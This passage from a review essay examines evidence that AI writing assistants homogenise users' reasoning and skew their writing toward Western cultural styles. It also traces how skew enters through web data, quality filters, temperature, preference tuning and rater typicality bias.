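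**People reason in different ways, and groups benefit from the variety.** In one study the review cites, Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. The evidence that variety helps groups comes from research on innovation and problem-solving, most of which did not involve AI.

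**Models reason more narrowly than people do.** Sourati and colleagues attribute this to training, which favours likely continuations, and to developers' focus on correct answers over varied methods. The evidence comes directly from tests of models, but it is mixed. Some studies found that models' judgements are close to the typical human judgement but vary less than people's do. Others found that models succeed and fail on different problems from people, which does not show that their reasoning is narrower. Much of this work tested models that are now several generations old.

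Usage figures support the claim that huge numbers of people get their ideas from the same few models. But those people may not all get the same ideas, because they ask different questions and start from different drafts.

The evidence that users adopt a model's way of reasoning is much weaker. The review cites an experiment in which people produced more ideas with ChatGPT but the ideas were less varied, and another in which writers tended to choose among suggested continuations instead of giving the model explicit instructions. Both concern the ideas people end up with, not how they reason. The review also cites Kosmyna and colleagues, whose recordings relate to effort.

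Sourati and colleagues suggest that users may come to see chain-of-thought, the step-by-step format in which models often work through problems, as the correct way to think and neglect intuitive or associative reasoning. They call this an "emerging but under-discussed concern" and cite no experiment that tests it. The concern therefore rests on an analogy with wording and attitudes, which people do pick up from assistants. People may also learn to reason step by step without giving up other methods. To show that assistants narrow reasoning, researchers would need to show that people stop using methods they used before, perhaps by repeating the animal-sorting task with people who have used the same assistant for months.

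Sourati and colleagues leave open whether habits of reasoning picked up from AI assistants last and spread until people across society reason in more similar ways. They say there is a lack of studies that follow the same people over time, which would be needed to find out. They compare this possible effect to echo chambers and to "McDonaldization", the sociologist George Ritzer's term for the way a drive for efficiency and predictability squeezes out local variety, but neither comparison is evidence about AI users.

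## Culturally narrow output and its effect on users' writing

Cultural differences are easier to observe in what people write than in how they reason. If an assistant leans towards one culture, its suggestions should reflect that, and people from other cultures who accept them may end up with text that fits their own lives less well.

### Four forms of cultural skew

Cultural skew occurs when generated text systematically favours the values, references or style of some cultures over others. In a fourth form of skew, the text gets a culture's references right but still portrays it as an outsider would.

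A model's answers to questions about values can differ from those of the people it was built for. When pollsters asked whether military rule would be a good way of governing the country, 30% of Indians said it would be very good and 17% very bad, compared with 4% and 63% of Americans. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) put the question to Sarvam-M, a model developed in India for Indian users, which gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. Many people, including many Indians, would welcome that answer, so a skew in values isn't always a fault. The answer isn't quite American either, since over a third of Americans chose something milder.

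Cultural references include foods, festivals and names. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) found that when people in India began an essay on their favourite food, GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first. When the topic was their favourite festival, it always suggested Christmas first.

Style includes how directly a writer makes a request. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, found that Japanese workers writing to a superior used more apologies and polite request forms than Americans did. A Japanese email without them could sound rude even if its facts were correct. Style also varies by profession. Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025), in *Research Borderlands*, had models adapt writing from one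 research community to another, and found that the models tended to make the writing more uniform.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, use the word "fjord" to illustrate the outsider's view. A model trained mostly on American text will probably associate the word with cruises and the film *Frozen*. A newspaper in a fjord town is more likely to write about ferries, bridges and fishing.

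Fixing one form of cultural narrowness can make another worse. For example, a developer who notices that an assistant never mentions Norway could make it mention fjords often, which would increase the number of Norwegian references but strengthen a stereotype.

### Comparing models with national surveys

Researchers first measured skew in values by giving models the questionnaires that social scientists give to people. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues took questions from the World Values Survey, which covers about 120 countries, and from the Pew Research Center's international polls. They compared the probability a model assigned to each answer with the share of people in each country who had chosen it. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. In the same year, Mohammad Atari and colleagues reported that the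 more a population's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled that population's.

Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) placed OpenAI's models on a map that reduces ten of the World Values Survey's questions to two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. According to Rettberg and Wigers, models given a simple prompt leaned towards the self-expression values common in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the models' positions on the traditional-secular scale varied considerably.

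Tarek Naous and colleagues found that models often favoured Western names, foods and drinks when filling gaps in Arabic sentences, even where the sentence implied an Arab setting. *Fluent but Foreign* cites a case in which an Arabic model linked prayer with drinking alcohol.

Later tests covered newer models and more developers. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which produces scores on six dimensions such as individualism. They added up the gaps between each model's scores and those of six countries. Five models were closest to the United States, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models were further from China than from any of the other five countries. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) also found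 that a model's country of origin doesn't determine its cultural pattern.

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 scored closest to Iran, but there is reason to doubt that this reflects a real cultural similarity. A model that gave middling answers to every question would score close to whichever country has middling scores, and far from a country with extreme scores on several dimensions, such as China. There is some evidence that models answer this way. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models answered on behalf of different countries, the results clustered near the middle of nearly every scale.

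Models built for a particular country haven't done much better. *Fluent but Foreign* compared six Indian models with six global ones. With an ordinary prompt, every Indian model was farther from India on the two-scale map than the United States was, so an average American would have been a better stand-in for an average Indian. On 94 questions that Indians and Americans tend to answer differently, three Indian models leaned significantly towards American opinion and the other three were roughly neutral.

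### Unstable answers

Khan and colleagues argue that the results of much of this research depend on the questionnaire as well as the model. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation. They varied whether the answers ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries (one standard deviation), so a model could appear to match a different country because the answer options were in reverse order.

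The team also tested models' preferences indirectly, by having them judge pairs of job application letters with the same content but contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters changed its apparent preference on several dimensions, sometimes by a lot.

An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found that it favoured some countries over others when they forced it to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time.

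This shows that the unequal treatment depended on the question, but the model may still be biased. Developers train models to treat people equally, and a question about whose life is worth more is an obvious place to apply that training. The forced choice is also closer to what a writing assistant does, because someone who types "My favourite festival is" will see one festival suggested, not "no preference".

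This criticism applies most strongly to exact distances and rankings. Luther and Brown ran each survey 50 times, which averages out random variation but not the effect of the wording or the order of the answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 points from the United States and GPT-5 was 87, but another version of the questionnaire might reverse their order.

The opinion results in *Fluent but Foreign* are more reliable, because the researchers asked each question with the answer options in up to 24 different orders and averaged the results. They also tested the models' factual knowledge of customs, and all 12 models did better on American customs than on Indian ones. But that test had only 20 American questions and 46 Indian ones, and the Indian questions may have been harder.

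The finding that models generally lean towards Western values also holds up fairly well, since several teams have reached it using different questionnaires and models. Khan and colleagues themselves say their results don't make survey tests fundamentally invalid. But a questionnaire is an indirect way to learn what an assistant will write, and researchers can study the writing itself.

### One plot for 236 countries

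In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Each prompt asked for a 1,500-word "potential" story of one nationality, such as American, Norwegian or Angolan.

Most of the stories have the same plot. The main character lives in a small town or returns to one, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and reconnects them by organising a community event. In the American version, she has usually left a stressful job in the city. In one Ghanaian story, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the hero organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. Norwegian heroines tend to meet forest spirits, who warn them that nature or the village is under threat. The stories contain almost no romance, and they soften or omit real-world conflicts.

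The local details in the model's stories are the ones a foreigner would expect. Its Palestinian stories almost always have an olive tree, and their characters show steadfastness or solidarity. A researcher who only counted national references would have concluded that the model adapts well to each country.

The researchers suspect that the plot itself comes from American storytelling, and they compare it to the Hallmark television channel's films. They may be right, but the American stories are no more realistic than the others. A woman who leaves the city to save her home town's old railway station is a cliché about America too. The researchers had no matching set of human stories, so although people's stories are surely far more diverse, as they claim, they didn't measure the difference.

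The results of free-writing tests also depend on the prompt. When the researchers dropped the word "potential", the model usually wrote in each country's language instead of English. They used a minimal prompt to see what the model does by default, and a writer who supplied characters and a conflict would get less uniform output.

### The language of the prompt

Japanese speakers can usually write to the assistant in Japanese, an option these tests leave out. Doing so changes the style of the reply. Sakai and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 54 work emails and counted markers of politeness and indirectness, such as apologies and hedges. Emails from Japanese prompts had 10.5 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for English prompts.

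Other cultural effects appear less consistently. Some psychologists hold that East Asians pay more attention to context and Westerners to the main object. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, models describing a landscape included more objects in Chinese than in English (10.7 against 8.9), as that theory predicts, but their framing of the space did not follow it. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested words like "this" and "that", whose meaning depends on where the speaker stands. Chinese speakers switched easily to another person's point of view, while English speakers found it harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same answers in both languages, and the models' answers were closer to the English pattern.

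Prompting a model in another language doesn't reliably make its answers match the opinions of that language's speakers either. According to *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), Chinese prompts helped American and Chinese models predict Chinese respondents' views on a few issues, such as capitalism, but didn't improve predictions consistently.

Some apparent cultural differences in writing may come from grammar. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorted image captions into those that describe the whole scene and those that focus on the main object. Translating the captions between English and Japanese shifted the balance by about 13%, even though the same people had written them.

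*Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), a survey of freelance writers, found that nearly half of the multilingual respondents used AI only in English, so it had no chance to adapt to their other languages. About 14% of all respondents felt that AI output didn't represent their culture at all, and another 26% felt it did so only slightly.

### The experiment in India and the United States

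Agarwal and colleagues tested whether skewed suggestions change what people write, which the evidence above does not show. They recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with inline suggestions from GPT-4o, each up to ten words long. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote unaided.

Each participant wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers chose the email because it might reveal values, such as attitudes to hierarchy, without mentioning anything obviously Indian or American.

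The researchers considered telling GPT-4o to make American suggestions, but left the prompt neutral because they found that the model made them anyway until the writer's own text gave it an Indian context. This makes the experiment more realistic than the ones on attitudes, in which researchers deliberately slanted the assistant.

In an average task, Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw and Americans accepted 19%. About 53% of the Indians' text came from the assistant, compared with 42% of the Americans'. One likely reason is that most of the Indians were writing in a second language, so a ready-made phrase saved them more effort.

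With the assistant, Indians' average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds, and Americans' fell from 232 to 161. Indians saved slightly more time, but the difference could be due to chance. These times don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the assistant improved Americans' efficiency more than Indians'.

The claim comes from another measure, words written per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Suppose two people both write 0.4 words per second, and one accepts two suggestions while the other accepts four. The first scores 0.2 and the second 0.1. The Indian participants accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score lower even if the assistant helped both groups equally. The researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

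They also report that Indians had to modify suggestions more often, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%. To test this gap, they compared 100 random samples of their data from each country. Drawing more samples would make almost any gap look significant. The percentages varied by four or five points from one sample to the next, so a gap of four points is weak evidence of a real difference.

In the study, essays by Indians and Americans on the same topic were more alike when both writers used the assistant. The average cosine similarity between their embeddings was 0.54, compared with 0.48 when both wrote unaided. Essays by writers from the same country also became more alike.

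This could mean that Indians moved towards Americans, or that everyone moved towards GPT-4o. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers compared assisted essays from one country with unaided essays from the other. The assistant moved Indian essays towards unaided American ones (*d* = 0.22) more than it moved American essays towards unaided Indian ones (*d* = 0.12). The difference fits a Western lean, but both effects are small. The Indians also took more of their text from the assistant, so their essays could move more in any direction.

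The statistical tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat thousands of essay pairs as independent observations. The pairs all come from the same 118 people, and each essay appears in dozens of them.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from an essay's embedding whether the writer was Indian or American. It was right for 90.6% of the essays written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the leave emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60% when the writers had AI help. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so the classifier could hardly tell the two groups apart in those emails.

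The result for emails matters because they weren't about culturally specific topics such as biryani or Thanksgiving, so the assistant must have removed subtler differences. Correcting the Indians' grammar doesn't seem to explain it, since grammatical errors fell by a similar amount in both countries. But two groups can become indistinguishable without either adopting the other's style. GPT-4o's most common suggestions for the email included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", and if everyone accepted these, Indians and Americans would have sent the same generic email.

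The evidence of a one-way change in vocabulary is stronger. Without the assistant, Indians repeated words more than Americans did. With it, the Indians' share of distinct words rose to the American level, which many teachers would call an improvement, while the Americans' share hardly changed.

One unaided writer wrote that for Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, the family worships the goddess Lakshmi, honours cows and lights earthen lamps. An essay written with the assistant mentioned lamps, fireworks, family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An unaided essay on biryani, a spiced rice dish, explained that the writer cooks it in the style of the Malabar coast, with nutmeg, and serves it with lemon pickle and date chutney. The assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". Both assisted essays are accurate, but someone who had never been to India could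 have written most of what they say.

The researchers selected these pairs as illustrations, and not every pair in the paper's appendix fits the pattern. An assisted essay on Ugadi, a new year festival in southern India, is at least as specific as the unaided essay paired with it. It describes the early bath, the prayers and the special dish offered first to the household's gods.

The evidence that people changed their choices is weaker still. Three Indians with the assistant chose sushi, and none without it did. Christmas was the choice of 3 of the 24 unaided writers and 5 of the 36 assisted ones, which is almost no difference. The paper also reports that 54% of Indians wrote about an Indian public figure without the assistant and 44% did with it. But the full list in its appendix has 23 of the 36 assisted writers choosing Indian figures, which is 64%, so the share was higher with the assistant.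 The 44% seems to come from counting the 16 different names instead of the 23 people who chose them.

### A change of text or of perspective

Only 24 Indians wrote without the assistant, so one person's choice of festival shifts that group's result by about four percentage points. The experiment can therefore detect broad changes in the text but not modest changes in what people choose. The Indian participants were also unusual in that about 85% had a university degree and all had found work on an English-language website. They may already have written more like Americans than most Indians do, which would have left the assistant less to change.

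Writing in English matters too. An Indian who describes Diwali in English to researchers they don't know may already be explaining it to foreigners, and the assistant's general phrases suit such an explanation. The same person writing to a cousin in Tamil would have no reason to say that the festival brings families together. GPT-4o might also have suggested something different in Tamil.

Agarwal and colleagues worry that repeated exposure to such suggestions could lead people to think in Western ways and to see their own culture as inferior, but the experiment didn't test this. A person who accepts a suggested line about happiness and warmth still knows which goddess her family worships, even if her readers don't find out. The experiments that did shift writers' attitudes used assistants that argued for one side of an issue, which a line about happiness and warmth doesn't do.

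Participants filled in a questionnaire about their personal values after writing, and the researchers used it to confirm that Indians and Americans differed. They could also have compared the answers of Indians who had used the assistant with those of Indians who hadn't, as a first check for a change in perspective, although 60 people would probably have been too few to detect one.

### Attempts to repeat it

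In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) adapted the same tasks for 149 people in India and the United States. Indians again relied more on the assistant, taking 44% of their text from it compared with 18% for Americans. But everyone had the assistant, so the study can't show whether using it made Indian writing more American.

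The study's main purpose was to test a remedy, which was to show people a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions about values before they wrote. People who saw the chart took 24% of their text from the assistant, compared with 36% for those who didn't, and their essays were less alike. This result is more encouraging than the failure of warnings to prevent attitude shifts, though using less of the assistant's text doesn't necessarily mean resisting its influence. Among people who had first answered the same questions about themselves, the chart made no reliable difference to how much AI text they kept. This is hard to explain and makes the main result less certain.

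*Fluent but Foreign* reports a writing experiment with 115 Indians, some of whom had suggestions from Sarvam-M, an Indian model, instead of GPT-4o. Sarvam-M's suggestions also led to Westernised or exoticised writing. This isn't an independent replication, because two of the researchers had worked on the first experiment. The unaided and GPT-4o groups are also the same sizes as before (24 and 36), so the participants in them may well be the same people.

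Sakai and colleagues came closest to testing this effect in another language. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write emails to a superior in their own languages, first unaided, then with a direct AI draft and with an indirect, apologetic one, in varying order. Japanese emails lost 3.7 markers of politeness and indirectness per 100 words with the direct draft, while American emails gained 4.9 with the apologetic draft. Drafts that matched the writer's culture changed the count by about half a marker or less.

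The paper concludes that drafts influence people more when they clash with the writer's culture, but this result can be explained more simply. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came straight from the draft. If people submit a draft almost unchanged, their email will have the draft's style, and the "shift" is just the distance between that style and their own. A draft that clashes with the writer's culture would then produce a larger shift even if the clash itself didn't make the draft more influential.

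Still, it is striking that Japanese workers left so much of a blunt draft unchanged when writing to a boss, even an imaginary one, though they edited it a little more than the apologetic draft. The Americans were more reluctant to use AI. Only 64% of them asked for a draft both times, compared with 97% of the Japanese, and the researchers analysed only those who asked both times.

The drafts were also deliberately extreme. The researchers took the 54 emails that the models had written, picked those that differed most in style, and translated them where necessary. A Japanese worker who asks for an email in Japanese would probably get something more polite than the direct draft in the experiment. The study shows that people will send text in a foreign style if an assistant offers it, but it does not show how often assistants offer such text.

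### Naming a culture in the prompt

The obvious remedy is to tell the model which culture to write for. Luther and Brown repeated their survey after telling each model which country it should represent. For seven of the eight models, this reduced the total distance from the six countries. Only Llama 3.1 got worse. The results varied more by country:

| Country named | Change in the models' total distance from it |
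|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

Every model told to be French gave survey answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France. This result has the usual weaknesses of survey evidence, but Tao and colleagues had also found that naming a country improves the match for some countries and doesn't improve it or makes it worse for others.

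Khan and colleagues are more pessimistic. They told models to answer as people from 15 countries would, and the models' answers differed from the human answers about six times as much as the countries' answers differed from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced that ratio to about two. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, because a model that gives one answer per question will usually be further from a national average than two national averages are from each other. The same is true of most real people.

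*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which covers 600 requests for personal advice and 12 languages, found that giving a model a cultural persona and having it write in the language itself change the style of its advice in different ways. In *Fluent but Foreign*, telling global models to answer as an average person in India moved them about 20% closer to India on the map of values. The same instruction hardly changed the Indian models' answers to the opinion questions.

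Models are most likely to produce stereotypes when the prompt gives them only a label, such as a nationality. Durmus and colleagues observed in 2023 that a model's answers on behalf of a named country could reflect harmful stereotypes about it. The stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected are the clearest case, because each prompt contained a nationality and almost nothing else. Given the word "Norwegian", the model adds the details that most often accompany it in the training text, so a story is more likely to include a fjord than a fish farm.

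An inline assistant usually offers no place to name a culture, but the writer's own sentences can provide that context. GPT-4o began to make Indian suggestions once the text it was given was recognisably Indian. A writer who pauses after typing "My favourite food is" will be offered pizza. If she pauses only after mentioning the Malabar coast and nutmeg, the assistant has better context than her nationality would provide.

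## How skews in training data reach the generated text

When people in India began writing about their favourite festival, GPT-4o suggested Christmas. The cause could be the web pages it learned from, the filters that selected those pages, its later training, or the way the software picks words from its probabilities, and fixing one may do nothing about the others.

### What is on the web

Language models learn mostly from web pages. Many of these come from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose monthly archives each cover roughly two to three billion web addresses (*Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, 2026). English accounts for 42% of Common Crawl's pages, but only about 18% of the world's people speak it (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, 2026). Hindi is the third most spoken language, yet *Chitrakshara* (2026) puts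 its share at about 0.2%, so there are more than 200 English pages for each Hindi one. W3Techs (2026) reports a larger share for English, 49.7%, but it counts websites rather than pages.

Language is only a rough guide to culture. For example, an Indian blogger may describe Diwali in English. Pages in one language also come from very different publishers. State media supplied between 0.2% and 0.5% of the pages in the English version of FineWeb, a widely used training set, depending on the crawl (*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gives the full list). Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that by August 2026, about 24% of the pages a crawler could reach contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was higher for English than for other languages, so new models learn English partly from older models.

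The most direct remedy is to collect more pages in languages other than English. Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, reports that 67 people have helped add more than 4,700 web addresses in those languages since October 2024. The crawler can follow links from these to many more pages, but it can only collect what people have already written. Nobody seems to have measured whether the added pages change what models write.

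### What the filters keep

Much of a web crawl is spam, menus or repeated text, so developers filter it before training. Some filters apply fixed rules, such as requiring a certain number of common words. Others are classifiers trained to distinguish a trusted collection, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, and they keep the pages most like the trusted ones. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) warns that classifiers may throw out good writing in dialects and colloquial language.

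In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran articles from high-school newspapers across the United States through a copy of GPT-3's quality filter. The filter was more likely to approve articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match measures of factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

*AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) tested ten filters on web pages where people describe themselves. It found that software for detecting English can miss English from some parts of the world, so it might discard an Indian writer's English essay on Diwali. *Data Caricatures* (2025) audited 16 filters, including some that use a language model to judge quality, and found that most of the filters were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American Language.

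Filtering can therefore amplify a skew. Suppose a crawl has three pages about Christmas for every page about Diwali, and the filter keeps half of the Christmas pages but only a quarter of the Diwali ones. The filtered data then has six Christmas pages for every Diwali page. A filter could also reduce a skew, but these audits suggest that filters usually favour writers who were already well represented.

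Developers can reduce this loss by adapting the filter rules to the language. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, reports that the default filters removed 21.3% of the documents in its collections of Arabic literature. The developers then dropped a length limit and changed the common-word rule to ignore vowel marks, which can stop software from recognising a word. After that, the filters removed only 4.3%. This result doesn't show how much the recovered documents improved the model's writing.

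### Learning to predict the next word

Pretraining mostly passes on whatever proportions remain. Suppose that in the filtered text, "My favourite festival is" continues with Christmas 70% of the time, Diwali 20% and Eid 10%. Each time the model predicts the next word, training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives the three festivals the probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, its average penalty is

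−(0.7 ln *q*₁ + 0.2 ln *q*₂ + 0.1 ln *q*₃)

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.80, when the model gives Christmas 70%, Diwali 20% and Eid 10%. A model that gave them 97%, 2% and 1% would have an average penalty of 1.26, because it would be penalized heavily whenever the text mentioned Diwali or Eid.

A model that matched this data perfectly would therefore suggest something other than Christmas three times in ten, but GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first. Unless nearly all of the relevant text was about Christmas, the skew in the data can't fully explain this result. Real models match their data imperfectly and may learn rare phrases poorly, but this kind of training doesn't favor leaving out Diwali.

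### Temperature

One possible cause is temperature, a setting that the software applies when it picks each token. At temperature *T*, it raises every probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so probabilities of 0.7 for Christmas, 0.2 for Diwali and 0.1 for Eid become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which rescale to about 91%, 7% and 2%. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of Christmas approaches 100%.

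A low temperature can thus turn a majority into near-unanimity without any change to the model. Developers of inline suggestions have a reason to choose a low temperature, because an odd suggestion interrupts the writer. Raising it is an easy remedy, but it can make the writing worse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had two models write poems at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and higher settings generally made the poems more varied but worse.

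Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because some skews are so strong that they must come from the model itself. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and they gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the more likely option was over a million times as likely as the other. Even at a temperature of 2, it would have been about 1,100 times as likely.

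### Preference tuning

Preference tuning can make a skew larger or smaller. In the usual version, the developer collects ratings of answers and trains a reward model to predict them. The language model then learns to score highly without moving too far from the model it started as, which is called the base model here. If the training worked perfectly, the result would be

tuned(*y*) ∝ base(*y*) × exp(reward(*y*) / β)

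Here *y* is a possible answer, and base(*y*) and tuned(*y*) are its probabilities before and after tuning. The number β sets how heavily the training penalises departures from the base model. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

If raters like all three festivals equally, the formula multiplies every probability by the same amount and the proportions stay at 70%, 20% and 10%. If they score Christmas one point higher than the others and β is 1, the formula multiplies its probability by about 2.72, which raises its share to 86% after rescaling. If they score Diwali two points higher, Diwali becomes the most likely, at 65%. A smaller β would make either change larger.

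Because the formula multiplies the base probability, high ratings during tuning can't easily make up for an answer being almost absent from the base model, such as when a filter removed the pages that mentioned it. With β at 1, a festival with a base probability of one in a million would need a reward more than 13 points higher than Christmas's to become equally likely.

### A preference for familiar text

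Zhang and colleagues argue that raters can narrow a model's output even if they don't care which festival it mentions. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They may therefore give higher scores to answers that the base model already considered likely, a tendency the researchers call typicality bias. In symbols,

reward(*y*) = quality(*y*) + α log base(*y*)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the tuning formula gives

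tuned(*y*) ∝ base(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(*y*) / β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which sharpens the probabilities just as a low temperature does. Suppose the three festivals are equally good answers and α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. Cubing 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.343, 0.008 and 0.001. After rescaling, Christmas has about 97%, Diwali 2% and Eid under 1%.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested whether raters favor typical text, using a public dataset in which people had rated answers for both correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimated strength of this bias, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its typicality relative to the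 other answer was one standard deviation above average rather than one below.

This is good evidence that raters choose typical text more often, but weaker evidence that they choose it *because* it is typical. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may well give clear prose a higher probability, so the raters could have been rewarding better writing. The bias may also not be limited to people, since base models tended to give higher probability to the winning answers in a dataset that GPT-4 had rated.

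Putting the measured α into the formula is also a problem, because the researchers measured typicality as an average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale is only 0.0057 on the formula's scale. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the exponent would be about 1.06, compared with 6.7 for a one-token answer. Typicality bias could therefore strongly affect which festival a model names but have much less effect on a whole essay about it. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size in a real assistant is unknown.

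### Who the raters are

Developers rarely say who rates their models' answers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the work of about 40 contractors. More recently, Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, mostly about labelling and moderation. Among the respondents, 33 had checked user preferences and 51 had worked directly for OpenAI. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. The researchers recruited respondents through a data workers' collective, so these figures don't show what share of all ratings comes from Kenya.

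Raters usually follow the developer's written guidelines, and those who need the work have good reason to score answers as the guidelines require. Their ratings may therefore reflect the developer's idea of a good answer more than their own, so employing Kenyan raters doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more Kenyan.

Tuning can change the opinions a model expresses and how varied they are. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Base models tended to resemble people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models tuned on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, and one of them often put nearly all its probability on a single answer. These models are old, and the survey covered only one country, but the comparison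 shows that an assistant's opinions can differ from those most common on the web.

*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that recruiting more varied raters isn't enough to correct the skew when the answers they choose between are too similar. For example, if both answers are about Christmas, a rater who would prefer one about Diwali has no way to show it. The paper surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, and their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 models. Prompting a model to produce deliberately different candidate answers made tuning methods significantly better at learning what different people wanted.

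### Rewarding variety

Developers can also change what the training rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DARLING. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a classifier identifies which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

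Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality score. The other two jokes keep their full scores. A strange but bad joke still scores low, because its low quality score is multiplied by at most 1.

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B, which had already gone through tuning, and trained copies of it in different ways:

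| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average number of distinct answers | Win rate on a test of answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| After rewarding quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| After DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Rewarding quality alone removed more than half of the variety, while DARLING kept it and produced better answers. This is strong evidence that the reward matters, because both versions started from the same model and were trained on the same prompts. The main weakness is that GPT-4o judged the quality, so the win rates partly reflect how GPT-4o scores text.

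Answers can also become more varied without becoming culturally broader. When a larger Llama model was asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, every answer was Amazon. After DARLING training, the answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, all American or Australian brands. A classifier would likewise count a Christmas market and a Christmas dinner as different answers, although both belong to the same holiday.

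### Hidden instructions and synthetic text

A finished assistant usually runs with a system prompt, which is instructions that the developer places before the user's text. The prompt can add a slant that was not in the training data, as the hidden instructions did in the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. It can also reduce an existing slant, for example by telling the model to ask where the writer lives.

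Developers also train models towards a house style. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, models should take an objective point of view by default. Such a rule might explain some of the balanced conclusions that models add to people's essays. Researchers often use models through a programming interface, without the developer's consumer system prompt, so their results may differ from what people see in the app. Even the fixed format of a chat may reduce the variety of a model's output, according to research cited in *Verbalized Sampling*.

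Skews can also enter through synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Wilson and colleagues note that about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. If the model that wrote them mentioned Christmas too often, Phi-4 would have learned from that text as if it were ordinary evidence about the world.
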